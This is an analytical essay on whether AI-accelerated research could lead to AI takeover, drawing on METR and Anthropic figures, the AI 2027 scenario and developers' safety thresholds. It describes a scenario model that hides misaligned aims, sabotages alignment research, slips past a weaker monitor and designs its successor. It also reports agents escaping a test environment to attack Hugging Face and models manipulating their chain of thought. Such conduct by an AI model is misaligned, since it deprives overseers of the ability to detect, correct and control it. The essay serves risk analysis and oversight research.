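METR estimated that progress had doubled, but it also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Researchers at Anthropic spoke only of "signs of life". AI helped mostly by assisting people.

Anthropic's automation figures support the same conclusion. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. If that work had taken no time and AI had helped with nothing else, researchers would have been 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as productive. Even the lowest uplift in the table above is much higher. Much of the gain must therefore come from work that people still lead, which a time horizon doesn't measure because it counts only what an agent finishes alone.

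The index began to climb faster in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month, had a 50% horizon of around five hours, and a year later the leading public models had reportedly reached about 40 hours. This was still well short of the horizons forecasters had proposed for a fully automated coder, which ranged from 1.5 months to ten years. Anyone who waited for one of those horizons before worrying about acceleration would have missed at least the first year of it.

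The trend in horizons would not have given a warning either. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. If the same rule held for Anthropic's index, a 1.9-fold increase in how fast that index rises should cut the doubling time almost in half. The reported doubling time instead rose from 89 days in January to about 110 in November. The two numbers come from different tasks and cover public models from every company, so a change at one laboratory could easily not show up in them, particularly if it mainly affects models the laboratory hasn't released.

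## From faster AI progress to takeover

Doubling the speed at which a company's models improve does not by itself make the company lose control of them. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control of AI systems, but the fifth premise of the takeover argument needs an explanation of how this would happen. The most detailed explanation is the *AI 2027* scenario.

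### From coder to successor in *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would appear in March 2027. They estimated how long people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next on a fixed stock of chips, and how much AI at each milestone would speed up software progress.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed of software progress with AI |
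|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | | 2,000x |

The superhuman researcher matches the best human researchers at everything, including research judgement, but is faster and runs in many copies. The superintelligent researcher is vastly better than the best human researchers. Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than people at every kind of thinking.

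The first step, equal to four years of human research, would take almost ten months at a constant five times the human speed and two months at 25 times. Because the speed rises during the step, the forecasters' simulation gave a median of about four months. The forecasters assume the coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but it speeds up overall progress only fivefold because experiments still take time and people still choose which ones to run. The three steps add up to about 118 years of human research, which the scenario fits into nine months.

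In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses its superhuman coder, Agent-3, to help build a superhuman researcher, Agent-4. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for getting results and appearing honest, and its aims differ from those its developers wanted. OpenBrain has Agent-3 monitor Agent-4, but Agent-3 is too weak to catch it. The company's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 has been sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

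In the darker ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims, and OpenBrain and the government give Agent-5 more and more authority. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, people have lost any real chance of controlling their future by the end of 2027, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control of the AI.

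### What the story needs besides speed

The step from coder to researcher requires research judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have enough, or nearly enough, of it. They gave a 55% chance that new training environments could teach the missing skills, and a 30% chance that teaching them would take new scientific methods.

Agent-4 also needs aims of its own. There is some evidence that current agents do harmful things nobody asked for. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and another that took over a page on a German wiki. These incidents are serious, but they don't establish that any system has a lasting aim which it hides during training and passes on to its successor. Anthropic raised its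 rating of the risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document.

For a takeover to follow, the developers must also fail to detect the problem or fail to act on it. OpenBrain's staff find evidence, but it is inconclusive, and stopping would give a competitor an advantage. Better detection would therefore help only if it produced evidence strong enough to change the committee's decision.

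Finally, the AI needs real power. In the story, people hand most of it over voluntarily. An AI might also be able to take some. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that models are already superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he points to their growing role in directing robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories.

### How speed could make control harder

Faster progress leaves less time to check each model. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and spends two months testing each one. If progress doubles in speed, a new model arrives every three months and testing takes two of them. At five times the original speed, the next model is ready after 36 days, before the testers have finished with the last one.

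Outside reviewers already face a similar problem. The Indian Express reports that one of the internal models in METR's assessment of Anthropic finished training in September or October, after the assessment had begun.

Faster progress could also quickly put the leading system far ahead of everything that might check it. If progress became 25 times faster, an auditor whose tools were three months out of date would be behind by what used to be 75 months of progress, or more than six years. This could affect governments, outside evaluators and rival companies' defences, none of which automatically speed up when one laboratory does.

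The argument is weaker inside the laboratory, where a developer can use its latest approved model to monitor the next one. The gap between the two models depends on the size of the step between them, regardless of how long the step takes. A company could keep the gap small by taking small steps and finishing its checks on each model before moving to the next, though it would lose some speed.

Monitoring can also get worse even if AI progress doesn't speed up. One of the main ways to check a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kahn reports Pachocki's warning that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this text, and that models can now do some complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. This limit would make takeover less likely if companies stop when they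 can't monitor their models, but if they continue anyway, faster progress makes the problem more urgent.

### Safety research, a fading loop and slowdowns

AI that speeds up research could also speed up safety research. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this circular because the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI.

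The reply can still work if safety research keeps up. Suppose a new generation of models used to take a year to develop, with a year of safety research alongside it. If AI makes model development five times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the next generation comes with the equivalent of less than five months of safety research. There is some reason to expect this, because AI has improved most on tasks with checkable answers, and it is very hard to check whether a model has the intended aims. In the scenario, Agent-4 also does the safety research itself. The best time to use AI for this work is probably before it reaches Agent-4's level, while people can still judge the results and the systems are too weak to sabotage them unnoticed.

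The loop could also fade before it produces anything able to take over. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this more than their scenario suggests. Their 80% interval for artificial superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so they give at least a 10% chance that the process stalls for decades even after a superhuman coder arrives. Their estimate of how long the last step would take if humans did the work alone has an upper end of a million years. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

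Ord doubts that the loop is as strong now as METR's headline suggests. He notes that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If that jump is treated separately, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't see that evidence and so can't settle the disagreement.

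Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year, and that AIs would then probably take over. Together, these estimates imply more than a one in six chance of takeover by this route. Someone could accept the first estimate and reject the second, because whether AIs take over depends on their aims and on whether people can control them, as well as on their capability.

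Developers could also decide to slow down. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

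Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two new versions of Claude on 9 November, two months after Amodei's appeal. The company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could still slow down, but doing so while competitors carried on would be very expensive.

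### Takeovers without self-improvement

AI systems could gain lasting control without a research loop. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes a world that depends more and more on AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. A shock such as a war then sets off many failures at once, and people can't recover control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government because these no longer need human participation. This is a borderline case of takeover because no AI system has to plan it.

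An agent might also escape from its developer, copy itself to other computers, and get more resources by hacking or by earning money. The attack on Hugging Face involved an escape and a break-in, and neither required the agents to improve themselves.

Horizons on research engineering tasks would give no warning of the first two scenarios, which depend on how widely people use AI and how much authority they give it. An agent could become very good at breaking into computers while it was still poor at AI research, so horizons on cybersecurity tasks might give some warning of an escape when horizons on research engineering tasks do not.

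### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that name levels of research automation at which they should strengthen their safeguards. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with both the pace expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

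The table lists these alongside the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version).

| Developer | Level | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First path | Replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| Anthropic | Second path | Help produce two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI | High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
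| OpenAI | Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomy | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

These thresholds describe either a job that AI can do or a rate of progress, not a task length. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came closer to using task length, with an intermediate checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's 50% horizon passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, but METR still considered the model's risk of catastrophe through automated research very low.

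Greenblatt's rule allows a rough comparison of the levels. An extra engineer for every researcher would at most double a company's labour, which would make research about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55) if the chips stay the same. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 3.5x, and making it five times as fast takes an uplift of about 19x. OpenAI's High level is therefore probably the easiest to reach, followed by Anthropic's doubling, with OpenAI's Critical level much further away. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to bring the same fivefold speed as the Critical level.

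### OpenAI's poll of 28 researchers

OpenAI's High level is based on giving each researcher a mid-career engineer in addition to their 2024 tools. OpenAI asked some of its researchers about almost exactly this arrangement. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

Taken literally, these researchers' answers mean they get more from the model than the High level requires. But the 28 may have been unusually keen users, and none of them had to give up an assistant to answer. These problems matter more than the small sample. If the 28 were a random sample of OpenAI's researchers, a 95% interval for the share who prefer the model would run from about 82% to 99%.

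The question also measured preference, while the High level is about impact. A researcher might prefer the model because it is available at any hour and needs no managing, even if a good engineer would add more to the company's results in a year. The level also specifies a "highly performant" engineer, a higher standard than an ordinary mid-career one. The poll is still evidence that OpenAI was at or near the High level by late 2026, but a trial comparing the research output of researchers working with the model and researchers working with an engineer would be much stronger evidence.

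### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already criticised this sort of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had a small sample, a leading framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported, since Opus 4.6's release, that the model had automated any important field of research.

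In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog post on the report found its case noticeably less confident, since the best task-based tests no longer distinguished its strongest models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

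METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, which is 1.5% short of the policy's threshold of two, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra thought it had, after reading METR's later assessment, which covers the period to October.

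Anthropic then changed its position within two weeks. In its stock market filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects.

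A threshold based on expectations can give an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check it without the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted from METR's report. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. In the 5 November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress and its position relative to the policy. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met its threshold. The company had disclosed its conclusion to investors before publishing the analysis.

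At this stage, Anthropic plans to keep a record of all critical AI development and have AI systems check it for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In the November filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

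### Public horizons and unreleased models

Public time horizons cover only models that companies have released or shown to evaluators. One of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July. In early November it was still unreleased and, according to 80,000 Hours, stronger than any model the public had seen.

The delay in public measurements matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose these measurements are four months behind a company's best model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon is 2.2 times the latest published one. If the company's own models improve twice as fast, the ratio is 4.7. The company could then have a model with a horizon of about 190 hours, more than a work-month, when the latest published horizon is 40 hours.

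A company can also stop releasing its strongest models. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives the public a smaller version of Agent-3 and uses the full model for research. Public time horizons would then be for the smaller model, just when the research loop was becoming dangerous.

Evaluators with inside access can avoid this problem, but they need time. On 5 November, METR published its judgement about the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. By then Anthropic had trained at least one stronger model. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators permanently within the leading laboratories, which could shorten the delay. That would not by itself let the public check the evaluators' conclusions, because a company could still redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's.
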